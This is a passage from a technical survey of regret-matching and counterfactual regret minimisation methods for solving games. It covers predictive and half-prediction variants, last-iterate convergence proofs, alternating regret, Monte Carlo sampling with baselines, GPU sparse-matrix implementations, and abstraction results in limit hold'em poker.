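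Instability does not explain every slow run. With plain RM+ on the same game, both players' strategies were stable, yet one player still built up large regret. Farina and colleagues attribute this to the lack of prediction.

### Three remedies and their price

All three remedies from 2023 keep the stored values away from zero.

- **Restarting.** Every stored value starts at a positive level, and the program returns them all to that level whenever none of them exceeds it. Each player's regret then grows no faster than *T*^(1/4), even in games with more than two players.
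- **Smoothing.** If the stored values add up to less than 1, the program replaces them with the nearest values that add up to at least 1. With predictions added, the sum of the players' regrets stays below a constant, so the gap shrinks like 1/*T*.
- **An extra gradient step.** The program takes a trial step, computes the regrets at the trial strategies, and applies those regrets to the stored values it had before the trial. This also gives 1/*T*, but each iteration evaluates the payoffs twice.

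Whether a floor of 1 is high or low depends on the size of the payoffs, so these methods need a step size and lose regret matching's insensitivity to scale. On the 3×3 game they converged far faster than the originals, with a fitted rate of about 1/*T*². On 30 random games with 30 × 40 actions, the restarted and smoothed methods matched ordinary predictive RM+. The extra-gradient method was more sensitive to its step size and sometimes did no better than RM+.

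Farina and colleagues also proved a fast rate for game trees, using a method that repeats the trial step until the strategies almost stop changing. This takes about log *T* evaluations per iteration. The step size the theorem requires was impractically small in their test games, and with larger steps the repetition often failed to converge. They therefore tested a version that the theorem does not cover, with a single trial step per iteration and the best of three step sizes. It beat predictive CFR+ in some of the four games.

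### The average, the best and the last strategy

"Converges" can mean that any of three gaps goes to zero: the gap of the average strategies, the gap of the best pair among the *T* pairs of current strategies so far (usually called the best iterate), or the gap of the latest pair (the last iterate). If the last iterate's gap goes to zero, so does the best iterate's, but the reverse need not hold, because a run can come close to equilibrium and move away again. To use the best iterate, a program has to measure the gap during the run and keep a copy of the best pair. If the last iterate converges, the program needs neither this copy nor a table for the average strategies.

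Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, give further reasons to study current strategies, including that averaging is awkward when a neural network represents the strategy, because one cannot simply average the outputs of successive networks. They ran four methods on the 3×3 game with the players' roles reversed, so that the row player loses the amounts in the table. The equilibrium is the same, because every action has the same expected payoff at equilibrium.

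In a 3×3 game, the gap of the current strategies was still around 0.1 after 100,000 iterations of RM+, alternating RM+ and simultaneous predictive RM+, and the best iterate showed no sign of converging either. Alternating predictive RM+ converged quickly. These results are empirical, but they matter for CFR+, which reduces to alternating RM+ when each player makes a single decision. Unless the 3×3 run would eventually have converged, Tammelin's finding that the current strategy of CFR+ comes close to equilibrium in poker does not extend to all games.

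Cai and colleagues proved that the current strategy of RM+ converges if the game has a strict equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the only best response to the other's. Nobody randomises at such an equilibrium, so the theorem does not cover games that require bluffing. They also proved that, on any matrix game, the current strategies of the smoothed and extra-gradient methods converge to an equilibrium, and the best iterate's gap shrinks like 1/√*T*. If the program also restarts whenever the distance between consecutive strategies has halved, the last iterate converges linearly, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration on average.

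### A regret vector that never shrinks

Zhang and colleagues obtained the fast rate in 2025 without a step size. They start from the length of the vector of stored values (the square root of the sum of their squares). The same regrets change the strategy less when the vector is longer, so its length works like the inverse of a learning rate. Under RM+ the length never falls, because the new regrets are at right angles to the stored vector. Adding them cannot shorten it, and resetting negative entries to zero cannot bring it below its old length. Under predictive RM+ the length can fall, because the player's strategy is no longer proportional to the stored values.

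The increasing-regret method restores it. The program adds the predicted payoffs to the stored values, then subtracts the same number from every entry, chosen so that the vector of positive entries has the same length as before. Suppose the stored values are 3 and 4, with length 5, and the predicted payoffs are 2 and 0. Adding them gives 5 and 4, which has length greater than 5. Subtracting 1 from each gives 4 and 3, with length 5 again, so the probability of the first action rises from 3/7 to 4/7.

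The program then corrects for the prediction error. If the payoffs turn out to be 3 and 0, the errors are 1 and 0. Their average under the strategy played is 4/7, so the corrections are 3/7 and −4/7. The stored values become 4.43 and 2.43, a vector of length 5.05.

The proof of the 1/*T* rate sets two quantities against each other. Each player's regret is at most a term that grows with the prediction errors, minus a term that grows with how far the player's own strategy moves during the prediction step. A player's predictions are wrong only because the opponent moves. Let *P* be the total squared movement of both players. Adding the two bounds gives, for some positive constants *a*, *b* and *c*,

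0 ≤ *T* × gap ≤ *a* + *b*√*P* − *cP*

The left side holds because a gap is never negative. If *P* kept growing, *cP* would outgrow *b*√*P* and make the right side negative. *P* therefore stays below a constant, and so does *T* × gap. The constant *c* is proportional to the length of the stored vectors, so the argument works only if that length does not shrink towards zero.

The 2025 version evaluates the payoffs twice per iteration, so that each player predicts from the opponent's strategy just before the prediction step. Its plain average converges at a rate of 1/*T*, which no method can improve on in the worst case, and its best iterate converges at 1/√*T*. The constants depend on the game and can be large. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* proves that the current strategies converge to a single equilibrium in every matrix game.

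In October 2026, *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* removed the second evaluation by using the previous payoffs as the prediction. The method has the same two rates on matrix games, with simultaneous or alternating updates. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026) then proved that the method's last iterate converges linearly if actions outside the equilibrium are strictly worse than those in it and the stored values settle at a high enough level relative to the payoffs.

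They express the second condition as a limit on the effective step size. In their units, the limit is 1/√3 for simultaneous updates and 2/3 for alternating ones, so the condition allows smaller stored values when updates alternate. They tested 240 random games, and all 163 with a unique mixed equilibrium met the condition.

### Regret when the players take turns

Most solvers update the players alternately, so the players' average regrets no longer add up to the gap. The 2019 repair of the CFR+ proof works because an RM+ update never leaves a player worse off, but an update that uses predictions can.

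Suppose a player has stored values of 1 and 1 and the last regrets were 1 and −1. Predictive RM+ uses the last regrets as its prediction, so it plays the first action with certainty. If the payoffs are now 0.1 and 0, the regrets are 0 and −0.1, and the next strategy is proportional to 1 and 0.8. The player's payoff against the same opponent drops from 0.1 to about 0.056 because the new regrets have replaced the old prediction. Low regrets therefore no longer guarantee a small gap.

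In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues repaired the accounting with alternating regret, a measure from earlier work on online learning. When players take turns, each strategy meets two of the opponent's strategies, the one before the opponent's update and the one after it. Alternating regret counts both. In the earlier notation, where player 1 moves from *x*ₜ to *x*ₜ₊₁ while player 2 is still using *y*ₜ,

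*R̂*₁ = max over *x* of Σₜ [2*u*(*x*, *y*ₜ) − *u*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) − *u*(*x*ₜ₊₁, *y*ₜ)]

*R̂*₂ = max over *y* of Σₜ [*u*(*x*ₜ₊₁, *y*ₜ) + *u*(*x*ₜ₊₁, *y*ₜ₊₁) − 2*u*(*x*ₜ₊₁, *y*)]

When we add the two lines, the terms *u*(*x*ₜ₊₁, *y*ₜ) cancel. The remaining terms from actual play cancel between neighbouring rounds, apart from the first and the last:

*R̂*₁ + *R̂*₂ = 2*T* × gap(*x̄*, *ȳ*) + *u*(*x*_T₊₁, *y*_T₊₁) − *u*(*x*₁, *y*₁)

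The two leftover payoffs differ by at most the range of payoffs in the game, so if both alternating regrets stay below a constant, the gap shrinks like 1/*T*.

The earlier game, in which both players pick 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, shows the difference. Both ordinary regrets were zero while the gap stayed at 0.5. In each odd round, player 1 earns one chip before switching and nothing after, whereas always picking 1 would have earned two, so player 1's alternating regret rises by 1. Player 2's rises by 1 in each even round for the corresponding reason. After an even number of rounds *T*, the two alternating regrets add up to *T*, which is 2*T* times the gap of 0.5.

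Nguyen and colleagues then require a bound on each player's alternating regret of the same form as before: a constant, plus a multiple of the squared changes in payoffs, minus a multiple of the squared changes in strategy. If the multiples are in the right proportion, the two players' terms offset each other and the 1/*T* rate follows. The increasing-regret method meets this condition, and so does half prediction, although its stored vector can shrink.

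### Why the multiplier is one half

A short calculation shows what is special about one half, in the simple case where no value needs resetting to zero. Let *Q* be the stored vector, *r* the regrets of the previous round and *r*′ those of the new round, and write |*Q*|² for the sum of the squared entries. The player's strategy is proportional to *Q* + λ*r*, where λ is the weight of the prediction, so the new regrets are at right angles to *Q* + λ*r*. Expanding |*Q* + *r*′|² and using this fact gives

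(|*Q* + *r*′|² − λ|*r*′|²) − (|*Q*|² − λ|*r*|²) = (1 − 2λ)|*r*′|² + λ|*r*′ − *r*|²

The left side is the change in a corrected squared length, which subtracts a small term for the latest regrets. With λ = 1/2, the first term on the right vanishes, so the corrected length never falls and grows only when the regrets change. With a larger λ, the first term is negative, so the vector can shrink until the strategy becomes unstable. With a smaller λ, the vector grows with every regret, even one predicted almost exactly, which also increases the bound on the player's total regret.

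Nguyen and colleagues proved the corresponding inequality with resets included, and showed that every fixed multiplier λ other than 1/2 fails their condition on some sequence of payoffs. For λ above 1/2, including full prediction, they constructed a sequence in which the stored values and the payoffs shrink together while the strategies cycle forever. The idea for this construction came from a chat with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. For λ below 1/2, they gave a sequence in which alternating regret grows like √*T* although the payoffs settle down. This second sequence needs enough actions, for example 26 when λ is 1/3.

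An opponent who is also learning may never produce such payoffs, so a multiplier that fails the condition is not necessarily slow in self-play. Nguyen and colleagues also searched for actual games where a multiplier is slow, and compared half prediction with a smaller multiplier on three of them. The smaller multiplier was 1/10,000 on the 3×3 game, 1/100 on a game with 11,002 actions per player, and 1/3 on one with 177,702. In each case its average gap fell like 1/√*T* late in the run, and its current strategies were still oscillating after a billion iterations. With half prediction the average gap fell like 1/*T*, and the current strategies reached the limit of numerical precision. They found no comparable game for multipliers above 1/2.

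The theorems also cover current strategies. For both half prediction and the increasing-regret method, the sum of the squared gaps of all the current strategy pairs stays below a constant *C*, however long the run. The smallest of *T* gaps is therefore at most √(*C*/*T*), so the best iterate converges at a rate of 1/√*T*. The gaps must also go to zero, since otherwise the sum of their squares would grow without limit. A further argument shows that the strategies converge to a single equilibrium, even when the game has many.

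### A game in which the order of updates decides the outcome

Half prediction provides the first proof that alternation can determine whether a regret-matching method's current strategies converge at all. The game is rock-paper-scissors with a useless fourth action. The entries are the row player's winnings:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
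| Action 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Action 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Action 4 | −4 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is to play each of the first three actions a third of the time. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, players who start by mixing equally are already at equilibrium and never change strategy. The fourth action prevents this. Against an opponent who mixes all four actions equally, the actions have payoffs of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and −2.5, so half prediction moves to the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and never plays the fourth action again.

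The game is symmetric, so under simultaneous updates both players always use the same strategy. It moves from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, and then to about 0.33, 0.44 and 0.24, each time further from equal thirds. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the strategies never converge. In the long run the gap stays at or above 1/√3, or about 0.58, an exploitability of 0.29. With alternating updates, the same method converges to the equilibrium from the same start. The average strategies still converge under simultaneous updates, because each player's regret grows no faster than √*T*.

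### From matrix games to game trees

Most of the fast rates apply only to matrix games. The table lists the proven rates for these games, and its last column shows which guarantees extend to CFR on game trees.

| Local method | Updates | Average | Best iterate | Current strategy | Proved for game trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM+ | either | 1/√*T* | none | cycles on the 3×3 game (measured) | average |
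| Predictive RM+ | simultaneous | 1/√*T* | none | cycles on the 3×3 game (measured) | average |
| Predictive RM+ | alternating | none | none | converges on the 3×3 game (measured) | nothing |
| Half prediction | simultaneous | 1/√*T* | none | fails on the 4×4 game (proved) | average |
| Half prediction | alternating | 1/*T* | 1/√*T* | converges | nothing |
| Increasing regret, two evaluations | simultaneous | 1/*T* | 1/√*T* | converges | average and best, on one condition |
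| Increasing regret, one evaluation | either | 1/*T* | 1/√*T* | converges | nothing |

The condition in the table comes from the weights in the CFR decomposition. When regret is measured against an equilibrium strategy for each player, the two players' weighted sums of local regrets add up to at least zero, which lets Zhang and colleagues repeat their matrix-game argument. But an information set has weight zero if the player's own moves under the equilibrium strategy rule it out. It then drops out of the sum, and the argument no longer limits how much the current strategy changes there. Their theorem therefore requires an equilibrium in which every information set has positive weight.

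Kuhn poker meets this condition. Player 2 acts only once per hand, and player 1's later decisions all come after an opening pass, which has positive probability for every card if α is below 1/3. A game fails the condition if some decision comes only after a move that has zero probability in every equilibrium.

Other work proves convergence in game trees by changing the game. In *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025) require every action to have at least a small probability ε. They also add a payoff term that pulls each player towards a reference strategy, which is updated from time to time. They prove that the current strategies of this modified CFR converge to an equilibrium of the game with these minimum probabilities, but give no rate. The method also reintroduces a parameter, the strength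 of the pull.

The largest open question concerns full-strength predictive RM+ with alternating updates, which is the equilibrium solver in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess. Nguyen and colleagues state that it has no general guarantee for the average, best or last iterate, even on matrix games, and Li and Huang's survey of last-iterate results, also from November 2026, lists none. Shrinking stored vectors make a proof harder but do not always slow the method down. On another 3×3 game, both players' vectors shrank between iterations 100,000 and 1,000,000, but the average gap fell at about 1/*T*. A proof would have to use the fact that the payoffs come from an opponent running the same algorithm, because against arbitrary payoffs the alternating regret of predictive RM+ can grow like √*T*.

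## The cost of an iteration: full traversals, sampling and parallel hardware

Convergence rates are stated in iterations, but the time an iteration takes varies greatly. The CFR pseudocode given earlier is in scalar form. It follows one pair of private hands at a time and visits every state of the game. Limit hold'em has about 9.2 × 10¹⁷ states, so a program that handled a billion states per second would take 29 years to make one pass. To reduce this time, a program can process many hands together, visit only a random part of the tree, or spread the work over many processors.

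### All private hands at once

In poker, only the private hands are hidden, so the public tree contains just the betting and the shared cards. A program using the vector form of CFR traverses this tree, which is smaller than the full game tree, and keeps a list of numbers at each node, one per private hand. A player's strategy cannot depend on the opponent's cards, so the program can compute it once and use it against every opposing hand. When updating player 1, the program passes player 2's reach probability for each hand down the tree and player 1's counterfactual value for each hand back up. Tammelin defined CFR+ in this form.

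Suppose two players use the betting rules of Kuhn poker with a deck of *n* cards. The public tree has nine nodes, four where a player acts and five where the hand ends. There are *n*(*n* − 1) deals, so the scalar form visits 9*n*(*n* − 1) states. The vector form handles two lists of *n* numbers at each node, or 18*n* numbers in total.

| Deck | States in the scalar form | Numbers in the vector form | Saving |
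|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cards | 54 | 54 | none |
| 500 cards | 2,245,500 | 9,000 | 250 times |
| 4,000 cards | 143,964,000 | 72,000 | 2,000 times |

The saving depends on a shortcut at the showdown, where comparing every hand with every opposing hand would take about *n*² steps. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Approximation through Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) describes how to do this in about *n* steps when hands can be ranked from weakest to strongest. For example, in a four-card deck, player 2's reach probabilities with the cards, from lowest to highest, might be 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 1. Each of player 1's hands beats every card below it and loses to every card above it, so its value is proportional to the total reach below it minus the total above it. This gives −1.2, −0.5, −0.3 and 0.7. One pass through the ranked cards, keeping two running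 totals, is enough to compute all four numbers.

Hold'em needs a correction because two players cannot hold the same card. The program takes the total reach of all opposing hands, subtracts the reach of the hands that contain the player's first card and of those that contain the second, and adds back the reach of the hand that contains both, which it subtracted twice. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses this method on a part of no-limit hold'em with 853 public nodes. The scalar form would visit 1,084,381,368 states there. The vector form handles 1,176 hands for each player at each node, or about two million numbers, 540 times fewer.

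The vector form suits games in which chance deals the hidden information and the players' actions are public. In Battleship, players choose their hidden ship positions themselves, so the public tree is harder to separate from the hidden information.

### Sampling part of the tree

Even in vector form, a full pass can take too long. Zinkevich and colleagues avoided full passes in their 2007 poker experiments by dealing one random set of cards per iteration. Lanctot and colleagues turned this into a general method, Monte Carlo CFR, in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*. In each iteration the program draws a random set of end states and ignores the others. Let *q*(*z*) be the probability that the draw includes the end state *z*, and let *c*(*z*) be what *z* contributes to the exact counterfactual value. The estimate is

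*ṽ*(*I*, *a*) = Σ_z *c*(*z*) / *q*(*z*), summed over the sampled end states that follow *a* at *I*

Dividing by *q*(*z*) is called importance weighting. An end state that is sampled one time in ten counts ten times as much when it is sampled, so the estimate equals the exact value on average.

In the first iteration on Kuhn poker, betting the queen had a counterfactual value of 1/6. If the program deals one random pair of cards, it estimates 3/2 when player 1 has the queen and player 2 the jack, −1/2 when player 2 has the king, and 0 for the other four deals. The six estimates average 1/6, the correct value, but their standard deviation is 0.62, nearly four times that value. Averaging over *T* iterations reduces this error only in proportion to 1/√*T*.

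Three versions of the method differ in what they leave to chance:

- **Chance sampling** draws the cards and then explores all of both players' actions.
- **External sampling** draws the cards and the opponent's actions, and explores all of the updating player's own actions. The sampling probabilities are exactly the weights in the counterfactual value, so the two cancel and the program simply adds up payoffs. If both players make about equally many decisions, a pass visits roughly the square root of the number of states.
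- **Outcome sampling** plays a single hand from start to finish and updates only the information sets along the way. Every action must have some chance of being drawn, or the division by *q*(*z*) would fail. If the opponent's moves come from the opponent's real strategy, its probabilities cancel, so a player can learn this way against an opponent whose strategy is unknown.

Lanctot and colleagues timed one iteration of each on four games:

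| Game | Full scalar traversal | External sampling | Outcome sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-card poker, 500 cards | 28 s | 99 µs | 46 µs |
| Goofspiel, 7 cards | 110 s | 150 ms | 150 µs |
| Latent tic-tac-toe | 38 s | 70 ms | 62 µs |
| Princess and Monster (a pursuit game) | 120 s | 28 ms | 85 µs |

In Goofspiel, external sampling completes over 700 iterations in the time one full traversal takes, which can more than make up for the extra iterations it needs. But the comparison in one-card poker overstates sampling's advantage, because the vector form would reduce the computation in a full traversal by a factor of about 250.

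Their error bound for external sampling holds with probability 1 − *p* and is 1 + √(2/*p*) times the bound for full traversals. This factor is about 15 when *p* is one in a hundred and about 1,400 when *p* is one in a million. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, in *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, proved a much better bound, in which sampling noise adds a term instead of multiplying the whole bound. That term grows like √log(1/*p*), so it is only 1.7 times larger when *p* is one in a million than when *p* is one in a hundred. With external sampling, the term depends on the range of payoffs and not on the number of information sets, whereas with outcome sampling it grows with the size of the game, even if the program explores as evenly as possible.

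External sampling is slow when the player has many actions, since it tries them all. In *Efficient Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization in Games with Many Player Actions*, Gibson and colleagues proposed sampling the player's own actions too, guided by the average strategy.

Johanson and colleagues' public chance sampling draws only the shared cards and processes all private hands in vector form. Each iteration is slower than with chance sampling, but it updates every hand the player might hold and averages over every hand the opponent might hold. After the last shared card in hold'em there are 1,081 possible private hands, and the showdown shortcut keeps the work close to that number instead of a million comparisons. The method approached equilibrium faster than chance sampling in both poker and liar's dice. Liar's dice has no shared chance events, so there the method is a full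 traversal in vector form.

### Baselines

Much of the noise arises because the program counts the actions it did not draw as worth zero, and scales up the value of the action it did draw to compensate. Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, replaced the zero with a guess, called a baseline.

Suppose an action is worth 10 and the program draws it half the time. Without a baseline, the estimate is 20 when the program draws the action and 0 when it does not. With a baseline of 9, the estimate is 9 + (10 − 9)/0.5 = 11 when the program draws the action and 9 when it does not. Both estimates average 10, but the baseline reduces the standard deviation from 10 to 1. A perfect baseline would remove this noise, and a bad one can increase it.

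Schmid and colleagues used a running average of past estimates as the baseline, which requires storing one more number per action. They also passed the improved estimates up the tree, so each decision benefits from the baselines below it. On Leduc hold'em, this reduced the variance about a thousandfold, and sampled CFR needed roughly a tenth as many iterations. Most of the gain disappeared when all actions at an information set shared a baseline, or when the program did not pass the improved estimates up the tree.

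### Why CFR+ loses its advantage

Schmid and colleagues also compared CFR and CFR+ on Leduc hold'em, using sampling but no baselines. The two did about equally well for the first million iterations. After about ten million, CFR was ahead, and its lead kept growing. Burch had already found that CFR+ did not beat CFR under sampling.

The floor at zero is a likely cause. Regret matching adds up its estimates, so errors in opposite directions cancel over time. RM+ keeps all of a positive error but erases part of a negative one whenever the stored value would drop below zero.

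Suppose an action is worse than the current strategy by 0.1 per round. Sampling estimates its regret each round as +1 with probability 0.45 and −1 with probability 0.55, which averages −0.1. Under regret matching, the total after 10,000 rounds is about −1,000, give or take 100, so the player has long since stopped choosing the action. Under RM+, the stored value keeps falling to zero and rising again. In the long run it is positive 82% of the time and averages 4.5, and more rounds do not reduce either figure. With exact regrets it would stay at zero.

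The stored values of better actions can grow, so the bad action's share of play may still shrink, but only as fast as the others grow. This example holds the average regret fixed at −0.1, whereas in self-play it would change as both players learn. The example makes it plausible that the floor interacts badly with the noise, but it doesn't prove that this explains the whole result. RM+ still has a guarantee under sampling, because the analysis by Farina and colleagues covers any regret minimiser with unbiased estimates.

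Baselines restore the advantage of CFR+ under sampling. On one small game, sampled CFR+ with baselines needed one million iterations to reach an exploitability that took ordinary sampled CFR about 250 million. The comparison was of iterations, not running time.

Without baselines, regret matching is the safer rule. Linear CFR also works with sampling, as Brown and Sandholm reported when they introduced it. Weighting iteration *t* by *t* doesn't erase any errors, and it raises the noise in the average regret by only about 15%. The default version of DCFR is less suitable in principle, because halving negative regrets every iteration acts much like a floor. Predictive methods have trouble with sampling because the last sampled regret is a poor guess at the next one.

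Farina and colleagues tested two methods that do not use regret matching on five games, taking the best of four step sizes for each method. With external sampling, follow-the-regularised-leader beat regret matching on four games and nearly tied on the fifth. With outcome sampling, regret matching did better overall. The alternatives usually won only with their best step size, so regret matching, which has no step size to tune, remains easier to use.

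### CFR as matrix operations

Graphics processors have thousands of small cores that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. A program that walks the tree recursively makes poor use of them. In 2026, Kim and Sandholm rewrote CFR as multiplications of vectors by sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros. Fast software for these multiplications already exists.

Their program gives each player a tree of that player's own decisions and observations. A vector holds all of the player's regrets, with one entry for each action at each information set. To apply regret matching, the program sets negative entries to zero and multiplies the vector by a matrix that adds up the entries for each information set. Multiplying by the transpose of this matrix copies each sum back to the actions, and dividing the regrets by these sums entry by entry gives the strategy. For example, if the regrets at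 one set are 3 and 1, their sum of 4 is copied to both actions, and the division gives probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. The same operations handle every information set at once.

Each level of the tree has its own matrix for the traversal. Multiplying by these matrices from top to bottom computes the player's reach probabilities, and multiplying from bottom to top adds up the counterfactual values. Another sparse matrix holds the payoffs, and multiplying it by the opponent's strategy gives the payoff of each of the player's lines of play. CFR+ and DCFR each need only one more operation on the regrets.

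The total work grows in proportion to the size of the players' trees, as in the serial version. The levels must be processed one after another, so parallel hardware speeds up a deep, narrow tree less than a shallow, wide one.

Kim and Sandholm ran plain CFR on an Nvidia RTX 4090 with 16,384 cores. They compared it with OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's open-source library of games and algorithms, running on a 12-core desktop processor. They also timed a non-parallel version of their own program. The table gives the average time per iteration.

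| Game | States | Graphics processor | Own program, not parallel | OpenSpiel, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 58 | 14.3 ms | 0.79 ms | 0.04 ms |
| Leduc hold'em | 9,400 | 25.2 ms | 51.3 ms | 13.4 ms |
| Battleship, tiny | 59,000 | 24.2 ms | 649 ms | 168 ms |
| Liar's dice | 290,000 | 38.6 ms | 1.31 s | 60.8 ms |
| Battleship, small | 2.3 million | 25.7 ms | 13.1 s | 5.38 s |
| Battleship, medium | 15 million | 19.4 ms | 8.45 s | 22.8 s |
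| Battleship, large | 52 million | 22.0 ms | 19.6 s | 89.6 s |

The time on the graphics processor hardly depends on the size of the game. In Kuhn poker it is almost all overhead, and OpenSpiel is about 360 times faster. On the largest game the graphics processor is about 4,100 times faster than OpenSpiel's C++ program and 27,000 times faster than its Python program. The paper's introduction gives lower maximums, 3,413 and 18,889, but the measured times give the higher ones. An earlier version, described in *GPU-Accelerated Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim, 2024), stored values for every state of the game instead of for each player's own tree, and was at most 204 times as fast as the C++ program.

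OpenSpiel is a general research library, not a fast solver. Kim points out that it works out the rules of the game again at every state it visits, whereas the matrix programs do so once, before the first iteration. The speed-up on the largest game is about 890 times when measured against their own program without parallelism.

Li and Huang state that this graphics-processor code is much slower than PokerRL, a good open-source poker solver, running on a single processor thread, but they give no measurements. Their timings make the claim plausible for poker. On the hold'em tree with 1.08 billion states, one thread takes 181 ms per iteration, or about six billion states per second. The graphics processor covers about 2.4 billion per second on the largest Battleship game. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Li and Huang remove some actions in advance and use a neural network on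 a graphics processor to estimate the values where their tree stops. Most of their speed advantage comes from the vector form and the showdown shortcut, which the general matrix method does not use.

With five threads, the time per iteration falls to 54 ms, a speed-up of 3.3 times, so about a hundred iterations fit into five seconds on an Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop machine. Memory bandwidth limits the speed-up. In a separate test on a small last-round subgame, without the neural network or the removal of actions, the program reached about a seventh of PokerRL's exploitability in the same time.

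The matrix method cannot easily skip unpromising branches, because changing a sparse matrix during a run is slow. It also doesn't allow larger games, since the matrices have to fit in memory. Kim and Sandholm see its main use in testing new variants of CFR, which takes thousands of iterations on games of moderate size. Such tests need some care with rounding. On the medium Battleship game, even OpenSpiel's two programs differed by a factor of three in peak exploitability.

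### Choosing between full and sampled iterations

The best guide to choosing between full traversals and sampling is how long a full iteration takes in the fastest available implementation. If there is time for a few hundred full iterations, full traversals are the better choice because they allow CFR+, DCFR and the predictive variants. A CPU is enough for games with fewer than about ten thousand states, while a GPU is usually far faster for games with a few hundred thousand to tens of millions of states. For poker, a vector-form implementation is the first thing to try at any size.

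When there is time for only a few full iterations, sampling gives a usable strategy much sooner. Regret matching or linear CFR is then the default, and public chance sampling is preferable in games with shared cards. In long runs, baselines justify the memory they use.

Full traversals are the better choice when high accuracy is needed, even in large games. Under sampling, reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many iterations once noise dominates. At the rate Burch measured for CFR+ on Leduc hold'em, full traversals need only about four and a half times as many. This is why the limit hold'em computation used full traversals on a large cluster. According to Farina and colleagues, the no-limit programs Libratus and Pluribus computed a rough strategy for the whole game by sampling, then refined it during play with full traversals of much smaller subgames.

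## Results in poker and other large games

In 2007 limit hold'em was far too large for CFR, so Zinkevich and colleagues ran the algorithm on a simplified version of the game, called an abstraction, and used the resulting strategy to play the real one. Most strong poker programs relied on abstractions for the next decade.

### The ten-bucket game of 2007

The simplified game kept all the betting rules and merged hands of similar strength. A hand's strength is its probability of winning, given the cards the player can see. Zinkevich and colleagues ranked hands by the expected square of this probability once the last card is dealt. Suppose one hand will always have a 50% chance of winning at that point, while another will become either a certain winner or a certain loser, with equal probability. Both win half the time, but their squared strengths average 0.25 and 0.5. The second hand ranks higher,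 which makes sense because its owner will know by the last round whether to bet.

The program split the ranked private hands into ten equal buckets, and split each bucket into ten again after every later deal. A player in the simplified game sees only a sequence of bucket numbers, such as 7, 9, 9, 3, and must play all hands with the same sequence identically. This left 1.65 × 10¹² states and 57 million information sets, compared with 9.17 × 10¹⁷ and 3.19 × 10¹⁴ in the real game. The simplified game was still about a hundred times larger than any abstraction solved before.

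Each iteration sampled one bucket sequence per player, so it visited only 18,496 states. Two billion iterations took just under 14 days on four processors. Within the simplified game, the resulting average strategy was exploitable by 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand (2.2 mbb/g). Exploitability was already below 13 mbb/g after 200 million iterations, when the program had visited each state only about twice on average.

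Zinkevich and colleagues also solved versions with five, six and eight buckets, and played the resulting strategies against each other in the real game. The strategy with more buckets always won. The ten-bucket strategy beat the five-, six- and eight-bucket strategies by 20, 14 and 6 mbb/g, and beat PsOpti4, half of the program that won the 2006 computer poker competition, by 55 mbb/g.

### What the simplified game hides

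The figure of 2.2 mbb/g is calculated for an opponent who sees only buckets, but a real opponent sees cards. In Kuhn poker, for example, player 2's only equilibrium strategy is to always call a bet with the king and to call with the queen one time in three. If the queen and king shared a bucket, player 2 would have to call equally often with both, so no strategy for the simplified game would be an equilibrium of the real one, however long CFR ran.

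For several years nobody knew how large this error was in hold'em. Measuring it means computing a best response, which takes only one pass through the game, but visiting every state would take years. In 2011 Johanson, Waugh and colleagues cut the computation to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72 processors (*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*).

Their program walks the public tree, as the vector form of CFR does. It passes down the probability that the opponent arrives with each possible hand, and passes back the best value for each of the player's own hands. To compute a best response, it takes the highest action value for each hand, whereas CFR averages the action values. If folding is worth −1 to each of three hands, and calling is worth −2, 0.5 and 2, the program returns −1, 0.5 and 2.

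Three savings made this fast enough. The program looks up the opponent's strategy once for all of the player's hands, which Johanson and colleagues estimate made it 110 times faster. The showdown shortcut described earlier made it 7.7 times faster, and merging deals that differ only in their suits made the tree 21.5 times smaller. The program also splits the tree after the first betting round into 24,570 independent pieces, which take about four and a half minutes each and can be shared among many processors.

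The first results covered programs from the 2010 computer poker competition. The middle column gives each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entry.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) | Exploitability in the real game (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (IRO) | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (TBR) | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
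| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Four programs finished within 9 mbb/g of Rockhopper, yet their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399 mbb/g. Match results are therefore a poor measure of distance from equilibrium. Human opponents do not find these weaknesses easily either. Polaris beat a team of professionals in 2008, although a perfect opponent could have beaten its five component strategies by 227 to 264 mbb/g.

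Johanson and colleagues tracked the strategy for a ten-bucket game like the one from 2007 over billions of sampled iterations. Its exploitability in the real game fell quickly, then slowly rose while its error in the simplified game kept shrinking. Exploitability in the real game stayed above 200 mbb/g throughout, roughly a hundred times the 2.2 that Zinkevich and colleagues had measured inside their abstraction. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. In another test, a Polaris strategy computed for a game that paid winners 7% too much was slightly less exploitable in the real game than the strategy computed with the correct payoffs (227 against 235 mbb/g).

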